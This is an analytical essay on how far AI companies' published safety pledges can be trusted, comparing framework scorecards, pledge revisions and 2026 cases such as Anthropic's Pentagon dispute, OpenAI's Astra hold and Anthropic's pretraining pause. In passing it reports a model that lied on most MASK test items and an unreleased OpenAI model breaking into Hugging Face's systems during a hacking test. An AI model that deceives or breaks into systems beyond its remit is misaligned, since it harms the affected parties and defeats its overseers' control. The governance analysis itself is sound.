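Stelling and colleagues, the SaferAI team, published their comparison in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. They scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. Scores range from 0%, for a framework that does not mention the subject, to 100%, and firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two others checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

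The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The scores are low partly because the standard, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, includes some methods that may not exist yet, such as reliable ways to quantify the risk from a new model. But the standard's difficulty cannot fully explain the low scores, since a company that copied the best passage any of the twelve had written on each subject would score 54%, three times the median.

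The results on pausing matter more to a rival than the total scores. Most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about a pause, and senior executives usually make the final decision. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools for companies than as a way for outsiders to hold them to account.

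Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the top score went to a text that Anthropic has since replaced. They also gave credit for having a rule, whether or not it was a good one. A company could set its danger threshold so high that nothing would ever trigger it and still score well for having one.

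A high score may even be a poor guide to whether a company will keep its word. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored best. Smaller companies may simply have had good ideas, but Stelling and colleagues also suggest that these companies face less pressure to carry out what they write, which makes an ambitious document easier to publish. A company can easily promise to halt work on a superhuman model if it is nowhere near building one.

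### How Google DeepMind and xAI changed their wording

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while the SaferAI team was working, so Stelling and colleagues could compare the old and new wording. The table lists the main changes they found between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A "safety case" is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

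| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | "Substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Threshold for cyberattacks | Two thresholds, with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Monitoring after release | Lists the evidence to use, such as attempts at misuse and continued testing | "Post-market monitoring" |
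| Updating safety cases | Google DeepMind "will" update them | They "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Who reviews decisions | Names three internal councils | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors' models | No provision | A release may be justified by how little risk it adds to competitors' |

The lost numbers probably matter most to a competitor. Under version 2.0, it could argue about whether AI had doubled the pace of research seen in 2020–2024. Version 3.0 does not specify which years count as history or how much faster is "substantially". However, Google DeepMind had never quite committed to the old figure, which it gave only as an example, marked "e.g." The old text also named the three councils, which told outsiders whom to ask, but it joined them with "and/or", which left open which council would review any given decision.

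The change in the last row brings Google DeepMind closer to OpenAI, which had added its competitor clause five months earlier. Version 3.0 also describes balancing "safety with innovation", but Stelling and colleagues complain that it gives no method for doing so. A competitor therefore cannot tell in advance how dangerous its own release would have to be for Google DeepMind to treat it as a reason to go ahead.

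Some of Google DeepMind's revisions, however, expanded its framework. Unlike any other company's framework, version 3.0 covers all four kinds of risk that Stelling and colleagues looked for, including harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with adding coverage of manipulation, misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and the use of models inside the company. The SaferAI tables list only changes that lowered a score, so they show that particular promises became weaker but not whether the framework as a whole did.

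xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final version in August. The main change was from "would" to "may". In the draft, xAI committed to having qualified outsiders test its safeguards. In the final version it said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. The draft promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, and the final version said that xAI "may" notify them.

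xAI also removed the draft's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July, between the two versions, it had released Grok 4, which did better on tests of cyberattack skills than those thresholds allowed. The order of events looks bad, since it appears that the company built a model that crossed its own proposed line and then deleted the line. But the line was only ever in a draft. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes that draft as largely placeholders and the August version as more complete. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that has no reason to flatter xAI.

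Stelling and colleagues do not conclude that either company became less careful. A company might tighten its internal procedures while simplifying the public document, or it might have learned that an old threshold was badly chosen. Neither revision came with a log of changes and reasons, which would have helped outsiders tell whether the company had become less careful. Stelling and colleagues contrast both revisions with Anthropic's version 3.0, which came with a long public explanation.

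The argument for change logs is sound, but a log's usefulness depends on what the company records in it, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's handling of their competitor clauses showed. A complete marked-up comparison of the old and new texts would serve a rival better, because the company wouldn't have to judge which changes are notable. The company could give its reasons separately, and the rival could decide how far to believe them.

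### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute examines a wider range of evidence than the SaferAI study, which covers almost nothing but documents. For its summer 2026 index, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of extremely capable systems), governance, and information sharing. It also sent each company a 35-question survey, and five answered.

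Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in only the areas they knew, and could weigh the indicators within an area however they liked. The Institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each area, and then averaged the six areas. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C and Meta a D+. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

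Small differences between these grades mean little. OpenAI scored 2.28, just under the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the Institute gives the grade as C in its table and C+ in its text. If one of five experts grading an area gave a company an F instead of a C, the company's score in that area would fall by 0.4 and its overall score by about 0.07, more than three times the margin by which OpenAI missed the higher grade. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the experts disagreed.

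The index's most relevant finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause, even though some of them have publicly backed a joint pause. Some experts on the panel called this a "moving goalpost". In the detailed findings, the Institute attributes the judgments on OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to just one of the seven reviewers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published policies support the finding for those two companies. "Voided" seems too strong for Google DeepMind, at least on releases. Under version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, it still releases a model only after an unnamed internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable.

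The Institute also reports that the same four companies reversed earlier bans on military use. This overstates Google's earlier ban, since its 2018 list did not rule out military customers. The reversals hardly affected most of the grades, because the panel explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case.

The Future of Life Institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several members of its panel share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, responded to the results by saying that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff." In its summary of the index, the institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Readers should allow for this lack of neutrality when the panel calls a safety plan "entirely inadequate", since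 a different panel might well have been kinder. It matters less for the claim that a company changed a pledge, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

Mistral objected to the whole approach. It told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because the businesses that use such models add their own safety controls. It also argued that openness is a check on "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". This is a fair complaint about indicators that assume the developer keeps control of its model, but it does not explain why Mistral has no safety framework. Mistral had promised at Seoul to publish one, and Meta, which had also released its models for download, did publish one.

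The index also does not independently confirm SaferAI's results. For the part on safety frameworks, the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, although its own panel did the grading. Both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had gathered their data separately.

### Promises that companies leave standing but do not meet

A company can let down a rival that relies on its pledge without changing the pledge's text. The White House commitments are a good place to look for this because their text has not changed since September 2023, so any shortfall must come from what companies do or disclose.

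Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. For example, they asked whether a company had outside experts attack its models, and whether it had a programme to detect employees who might steal model weights. They used evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024 to answer each question for 16 companies, giving 480 scores. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

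The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple scored lowest with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92%, but many received full marks there because they make no audio or image models. The eight that do make them averaged 84%, still the highest for any commitment. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, where most had shown nothing. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. Scoring Palantir, a data company that works for the military, at 0 in one calculation and 100 in the other would produce exactly this gap.

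Companies may have kept more of their promises than the average score of 53% suggests, because several may have protected their model weights well but not disclosed this for security reasons. The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. They also could not tell whether companies would have acted the same way without the commitments. Every company reported what its models can do, for example, but companies also have a marketing reason to do this.

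The table sets the three studies side by side for seven of the companies.

| Company | Text of framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | 83% |
| Google | 20% | C | 77% |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | 67% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | 67% |
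| xAI | 16% | F | Did not sign |

OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% are compatible because Wang and colleagues gave a point for any step that met a minimum standard, while the SaferAI team compared frameworks with the rules for nuclear power stations and aircraft. Anthropic comes first or second in every column, yet it also made the best-known retraction. A company with a detailed policy earns good marks but also has many commitments it could later retract. Mistral, which failed the Future of Life Institute's index, never wrote a framework and so has none to weaken.

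The Seoul commitments offer a simpler test, because outsiders can check whether the signatories published what they promised. Twelve of the twenty published frameworks. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index of these documents, six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. So about 60% clearly did what they had promised, some of them late, including xAI. This is probably the closest figure in the record to a true success rate, because governments fixed the list of companies before anyone knew which would deliver. But writing a document is the easiest of the commitments, and a rival should not expect the same rate for the harder ones.

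Some companies publish a rule and then seem not to follow it. Gallagher describes three cases that the Midas Project has collected:

- xAI's August 2025 framework barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. It said that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding.
- In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cyberattack skills. Critics said that the rating should have triggered safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.
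- The same month Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the score on a difficult reasoning test rose to 84.6%, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new risk tests after any material gain in performance. It first pointed to the tests of the older model, then said that it had run additional ones.

The xAI case is the clearest because the company's rule included a number that it failed to meet. The other two cases depend on how one reads the text, and no outside body had the authority to settle them. Critics found all three only because the wording was specific enough to compare with a release. If OpenAI had written that it would apply safeguards "as appropriate", nobody could have shown that it failed to do so.

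A rival should probably worry more about an unmet promise than a changed one. Observers can see when a text changes, but people keep trusting an unmet promise after the company has stopped following it. The two failures are also connected. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic as saying that the old Responsible Scaling Policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. A company that refused on principle to change its pledges would face the same pressure and might give in without outsiders seeing, yet it would look the most reliable if judged only by the number of pledges withdrawn.

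A few companies have promised audits, which could catch this. According to Stelling and colleagues, G42 committed to a yearly outside audit of whether it follows its framework. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic committed to roughly yearly outside reviews of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. Seven of the twelve frameworks do not mention internal audit.

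Even a strict auditor can check a company only against the document the auditor is given. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher criticises it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and predicts that an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant, because the framework was easy to follow. A foreign government told that an AI company has passed an audit should therefore ask which of the company's promises the auditor checked.

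### How long pledges have lasted

Pledges can also be compared without these scores, by measuring how long they last. The table does this for three well-known pledges. The Anthropic dates follow METR's *Published company policies*, which lists every version of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Pledge | Made | Withdrawn or replaced | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's promise not to build weapons | June 2018 | February 2025 | 80 months |
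| Anthropic's pause commitment | September 2023 | February 2026 | 29 months |
| xAI's first framework | February 2025 | August 2025 | 6 months |

These three pledges lasted about three years on average, but they are in the table only because they ended. Their average therefore can't be used to estimate how long pledges usually last or how many fail.

The three pledges stood for 115 months in total and ended three times, a rate of roughly 31 endings a year for every 100 pledges. Now suppose that ten other pledges, made over the same years, have each stood for 30 months and are still in force. These ten are hypothetical, but the number is plausible when a single framework contains dozens of promises. Including them raises the total to 415 months with the same three endings and lowers the rate to about 9 a year for every 100 pledges, so a rival who had looked only at the failures would have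 overestimated the danger more than threefold.

Some frameworks that have stayed in force are easy to find. When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework had been in force for more than 13 months. xAI's August 2025 framework had been in force for more than nine months, longer than the draft it replaced. These cases tend to be missing from the record because journalists rarely report that a framework is still in place.

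Counting the pledges that remain in company texts can also overstate how reliable they are. Such a count would treat xAI's rule about lying models as a success, although the company released a model that exceeded the limit within a week. It would do the same for Mistral's promise to write a framework.

How long a pledge lasted depends on how the pledge is defined. Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted 29 months, but it was unilateral for only about 13 of them, until the company added its competitor clause in October 2024. xAI's first framework was a draft, and replacing a draft is arguably not withdrawing a pledge. A framework also contains many promises. If Google DeepMind rewrote five clauses and left thirty alone, an analyst could count one failed framework or five failed promises out of thirty-five, and the two counts would give very different impressions of the company's reliability.

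Failure rates are also most informative when each case is independent, and collecting more cases would not make them so. AI companies watch one another closely. OpenAI added a competitor clause six months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind added its allowance for marginal risk five months after that. The timing does not prove that they copied each other, since all three faced similar commercial pressure, but their decisions were hardly independent.

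Under a standard statistical correction, *n* cases with an average correlation of *r* carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Three companies with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 1.5 independent cases. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it may be growing, because several companies now measure their own risk against other companies' models. Meta's threshold, for instance, applies only if its model would "uniquely" make an attack possible. Stelling and colleagues warn that under such rules, a company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the rest. So if one company drops a pledge, a rival should not assume that the others' similar pledges are as safe as before.

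### Looking for a complete log

Calculating a proper rate would require recording every change to every pledge, including those that strengthened it. Existing trackers cover part of this.

METR's lists are neutral and cover many companies. They show, for example, that Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in under three years, but not what changed between versions. The Midas Project's tracker, Watchtower, follows both changes to company policies and apparent violations of them. It goes into much more depth, but a campaign group that looks for broken promises will naturally find more of those than quiet improvements.

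ConductAtlas (2026), an automated service, seems to be the closest thing to a complete log. It saves dated copies of company pages, compares them and rates the severity of each change. On 21 July 2026 it recorded that OpenAI had changed the reference section of its Frontier Governance Framework, replacing an article about teenagers with one about AI models that work for long periods. It rated the change as low severity. Nine days earlier, it had logged a formatting-only update to the same page. Because the log includes changes this small, its entries are unlikely to have been picked to make a point.

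The service still does not yield a failure rate. A severity rating measures how much an edit matters, not whether it strengthens or weakens a pledge, and a rewritten threshold for AI research could do either. Counting every edit would also mix a few important changes with hundreds of trivial ones. The service appears to be a commercial product for lawyers and compliance staff, who mainly need to know whether their own obligations have changed. Comparing web pages cannot show whether a company is doing what they say.

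A researcher could get much closer by combining these methods. She would list the separate promises in all twelve frameworks on a fixed date, before knowing which would change. Raters who could not see the company's name or which text was newer would then mark whether each old clause or its replacement was stricter. She would also count the promises that stayed the same and note which of them the company had been under any pressure to break. Stelling and colleagues have already done part of this work. Their 780 scores are a baseline, and they keep their method fixed so that they can score later versions the same way. Their criteria would also pick up improvements that a list of broken promises leaves out, such as Anthropic's decision to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve outside reviewers.

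## Promises kept at a cost

Counts of changed and unchanged pledges treat every kept promise alike, even if the company never had a reason to break it. A rival learns more from the rare cases in which keeping a promise hurt the company. Three possible cases occurred in 2026. Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use and lost its business with the Pentagon. OpenAI held up work on a model called Astra because of its hacking ability. In November, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models. The cases differ in whether a written pledge required the restraint, who decided when the company had done enough, and how much the company lost.

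### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon had used Claude for military purposes since 2024, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, and in July 2025 Anthropic won one of the four contracts worth up to $200 million. The two sides then disagreed over terms. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected any restrictions, citing national security, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

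The government took its business elsewhere, and in letters dated 3 March 2026 the Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, making it the first American company to be given that label, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The label stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued six days later in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes, both set out in Anthropic's appeal brief (2026).

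| Statute behind the label | Court | Rulings in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal district court in San Francisco | Suspended the label on 26 March; found it unlawful on 27 August |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the label on 8 April; upheld it on 25 September |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she also noted the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, the company it called a danger.

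The Washington court decided a separate question under the other statute. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a security risk in keeping Claude in its systems. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) also reported the decision. Anthropic had won the other case, but this second label still shut it out of Pentagon work. It said it was considering a further appeal.

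No outside body could have stopped Anthropic from accepting the Pentagon's terms, and the company could have rewritten its usage policy as quickly as OpenAI rewrote its own in January 2024. Softer wording was probably available too, since OpenAI soon signed a contract whose limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic refused anyway, and by late September it was still fighting the label in court. Outsiders could see the refusal without an audit because the Pentagon announced the consequences.

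The direct cost was modest for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and a $200 million contract is about a quarter of one per cent of that. In April the appeals court described the harm to the company as "relatively contained", according to MeriTalk. Government lawyers also told the San Francisco court that the government's label did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

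But Anthropic knew none of this when it refused. The strength of a costly signal depends on the loss a company expects, and Anthropic had to allow for the possibility that the whole defence industry would stop buying from it. Its refusal is the best evidence in the record that an AI company will keep a promise under heavy pressure. In the worked example about updating beliefs, after one promise held under pressure, the chance that the next would hold rose from 0.66 to 0.79.

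That example assumes that a company is either firm or flexible about everything, but Anthropic is evidently firm about some commitments and not others. It withdrew its pause commitment on 24 February, within days of the breakdown in its talks with the Pentagon. A foreign government should therefore think it more likely that Anthropic will keep its limits on military use, but has little reason to become more confident in its promises about how fast it develops AI.

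### What the two limits left out

One criticism is that Anthropic's limits still allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in lethal strikes. Suppose an analyst asks Claude to sort intercepted messages and suggest targets abroad, and an officer approves an attack on one of them. Neither limit applies, because the weapon is not fully autonomous and the surveillance is not domestic. Someone who hears that Anthropic stood up to the Pentagon may well think it refused more than it did.

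The criticism of the limits' scope is fair, though it doesn't make Anthropic's refusal less sincere. Like OpenAI's red lines, the two limits protect Americans much more than foreigners, which affects who can rely on them. A foreign defence ministry worried about faster American targeting gained almost nothing from Anthropic's stand, however firmly the company kept to it.

The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD. If so, the dispute was mainly over who would decide in future. Anthropic would not rely on the Pentagon's stated intentions and wanted a written assurance. A competitor weighing Anthropic's stated intentions is in much the same position, and by Anthropic's own standard it should ask for something firmer.

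Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, made a similar complaint on the Pentagon's behalf. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a technology the military depends on, because commanders cannot then be sure what the supplier will allow. That worry is reasonable for any customer, but it supports choosing a different supplier more clearly than it supports the label.

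The September ruling could also weaken other companies' promises. If the government can lawfully treat a supplier like Anthropic as a security risk after a dispute of this kind, every AI company has to expect harsher consequences for setting its own limits. Fewer companies are likely to keep such limits, though any that do despite the ruling will have given stronger evidence of their resolve.

### OpenAI holds back Astra

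OpenAI's restraint over Astra was more clearly based on a written pledge. In its Preparedness Framework, the company promised to halt work on a "Critical" model until it has specified the safeguards. One way for a model to reach that level for cyberattacks is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, all without human help. No OpenAI model had reached that level before.

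OpenAI first paused some of its training before it had issued any warning about Astra. It did so because another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. OpenAI later explained the schedule in *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face breach | Paused some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks |
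| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra; paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Classed Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release; kept some smaller experimental runs on hold |

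OpenAI published its concerns about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and said it had reached its conclusion only the night before. Competitors and foreign governments therefore learned of it almost as early as possible. OpenAI also had an incentive to find Astra less capable, since a lower rating would have meant fewer obligations. Putting the model in the most dangerous category is some evidence that OpenAI took the framework seriously, although customers also learned from the announcement how powerful the model was.

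The framework did not require all of this restraint. OpenAI attributed the two-week pause to the Hugging Face breach and said that Astra had played no part in it. The stricter rules of 7 August did follow from the framework, but OpenAI stopped only the work that did not yet meet them. After the pause, it continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls.

OpenAI answered for itself the two questions that determine whether that satisfied the pledge: whether a model counts as Critical when the company merely cannot rule it out, and whether the controls it was introducing in August were the safeguards it had promised to specify first. A competitor who read the pledge literally might well have expected all development of Astra to stop on 7 August.

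OpenAI formally classed Astra as Critical on 1 September and, in the same announcement, declared the model's safeguards sufficient. OpenAI therefore never publicly had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, the situation its strictest promise was written for. The timing may simply reflect how long the evidence took to collect. But if a company can announce the danger and the remedy together, outsiders can't see whether it would have stopped without a remedy.

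OpenAI also made the final judgment itself. It had said in August that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities, but it gave none of them a veto over the release. OpenAI did not mention its competitor clause in either announcement. Because it has promised to publicly acknowledge any use of the clause, this omission is mild evidence that OpenAI did not use it.

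Outsiders cannot calculate exactly how much OpenAI gave up by delaying Astra, because it did not say when it had planned to release the model. The company cleared Astra 25 days after its first warning. The drawbacks continued after that, since OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities at first, and it expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. This was a real sacrifice in a fast-moving market, but a short one. Competitors learned that OpenAI would slow down for several weeks when it expected to solve the problem, but they did not learn whether it would stop for a year if it couldn't.

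### Rewriting the rule while applying it

Eleven days after its warning about Astra, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company said that models were now approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. In April 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Astra arrived before the update, so the company had to apply the old text while revising it.

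A competitor has reason to be wary. The Critical rules were the part of the framework that would restrain OpenAI most, and OpenAI began changing them almost as soon as they applied. It could also make what it had just done for Astra the new standard, even if the old one required more.

There is a good case for OpenAI too. Nobody can write detailed safeguards for a kind of model that does not exist yet, and the first such model is bound to show where the rules are vague. OpenAI also announced the rewrite before finishing it, which was more open than most of the changes described so far. When it cleared Astra two weeks later, it still used the definition of Critical from 7 August, so it did not redefine the threshold in order to release the model. It did not say that day when a new version would appear.

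The rewrite will be easier to judge than Astra's release. If OpenAI keeps the promise to halt and specifies the safeguards a Critical model needs, its experience with Astra will have led it to strengthen the pledge. But if OpenAI replaces the promise with a general commitment to proceed carefully, it will have dropped the framework's most demanding requirement once a model reached the threshold for it.

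### What Anthropic paused in November

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On 30 November he published a second essay describing what Anthropic had done. Its six-week measure applied to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, in which the model learns from a huge body of data. Some news reports confused this measure with a separate pause on the model's release. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), for example, applied the six weeks to the release, although the passage it quotes gives no date for the release pause.

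| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve; no date | The filters were not yet good enough for more capable models |
| Full use of one frontier model inside the company | No dates given | It was still testing the model and strengthening its monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment |
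| Use of each new frontier model to help improve later ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment | To give researchers time to study the model first |

Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the pretraining delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He added that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

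Amodei called these actions "voluntary and unilateral", so he was not claiming that a pledge required them. The Responsible Scaling Policy no longer contained a general duty to pause. Anthropic also decides when its filters are good enough and when pretraining can begin. Amodei said only that he hoped to formalise such steps over time.

However, Anthropic has made it somewhat easier for outsiders to check its conduct. In September it pledged to give independent evaluators access like that of employees, and it kept the pledge within about three months. CyberScoop reported that by the end of November the company had brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic had also let METR examine internal data and interview staff, and METR then reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, an unflattering finding for a company calling for a slowdown.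 Evaluators with this kind of access should be able to tell whether Anthropic has started a large training run, but they cannot prevent one.

### How much the November delay cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right up to a point, since a six-week delay gives away nearly half the lead if a competitor is three months behind. Anthropic gave up more than good publicity alone would have required. Besides accepting the delay, it was moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

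But Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so serious that someone inside would expose it. That is plausible if the pause was an outright lie, but less so if it was partly convenient, because employees might not see that as deception.

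In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thought this figure was slightly too low. He expected a longer delay from the 14-day wait, which Anthropic calls an experiment. If Anthropic kept to it while AI was taking over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

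Lifland estimates how much time the world gains, not what Anthropic loses. Holding back a finished product can reduce a company's sales without slowing research at all, and the release pause probably has this effect. Nobody outside Anthropic can quantify the lost sales, because the company has not said which launches it postponed or for how long.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to Ortutay. If they rose because of the pause, the pause was not a costly signal, at least for shareholders, and a less sincere company could profit from copying it. But the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the pause, because Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, which might also have excited investors.

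Competition gave Anthropic a reason to keep going, but it also had reasons to pause. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day it went public, safety researchers had broken with it, and American voters had just shown their hostility to AI in the midterm elections. A pause that pleases critics and lawmakers is weaker evidence that the company will keep its promises than a refusal that angers the Pentagon. It shows that Anthropic will slow down when many people want it to, but a competitor needs to know what it will do once those people lose interest.

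### Can a rival rely on restraint that no text requires?

One could conclude from the November pause that a company that holds back without a binding pledge shows good intentions at the time but gives rivals no assurance about what it will do later. Kydland and Prescott's argument about time inconsistency supports this. Anthropic preferred to wait in November, but it may prefer to go ahead in January if another company has released a better model, and nothing in its policies would prevent that.

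The usual reply is that a company's conduct is better evidence than its written policies. Anthropic's best-known pause came after it had withdrawn its pause commitment, while xAI broke its written limit on lying by its models within a week. Anyone who predicted either company's behaviour from its documents would have been wrong. How a company acts when restraint would hurt its business also reveals its priorities, which a policy cannot do because it is easy to write.

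A company's past sacrifices for safety are evidence of its character, so "nothing to rely on" is too strong. Each real sacrifice should make a rival think the company somewhat more likely to make another. But the rival also has to count the times the company chose differently. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that are not obvious. Companies are also much more willing to announce their restraint than to disclose that they considered slowing down and decided against it.

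A rival can't learn from even a perfect record how long a company's restraint will last. Suppose a competitor would delay its own training run for six weeks if it expected Anthropic to hold back for all six. If Anthropic reconsiders every week and has a 10% chance of resuming each time, the chance that it holds back throughout is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A six-week promise from a company that keeps 79% of its promises would be much more reliable. To match that without a promise, Anthropic would need a weekly chance of resuming below about 4%. These figures are invented, but they show why a rival can think well of a company and still be unable to plan around it.

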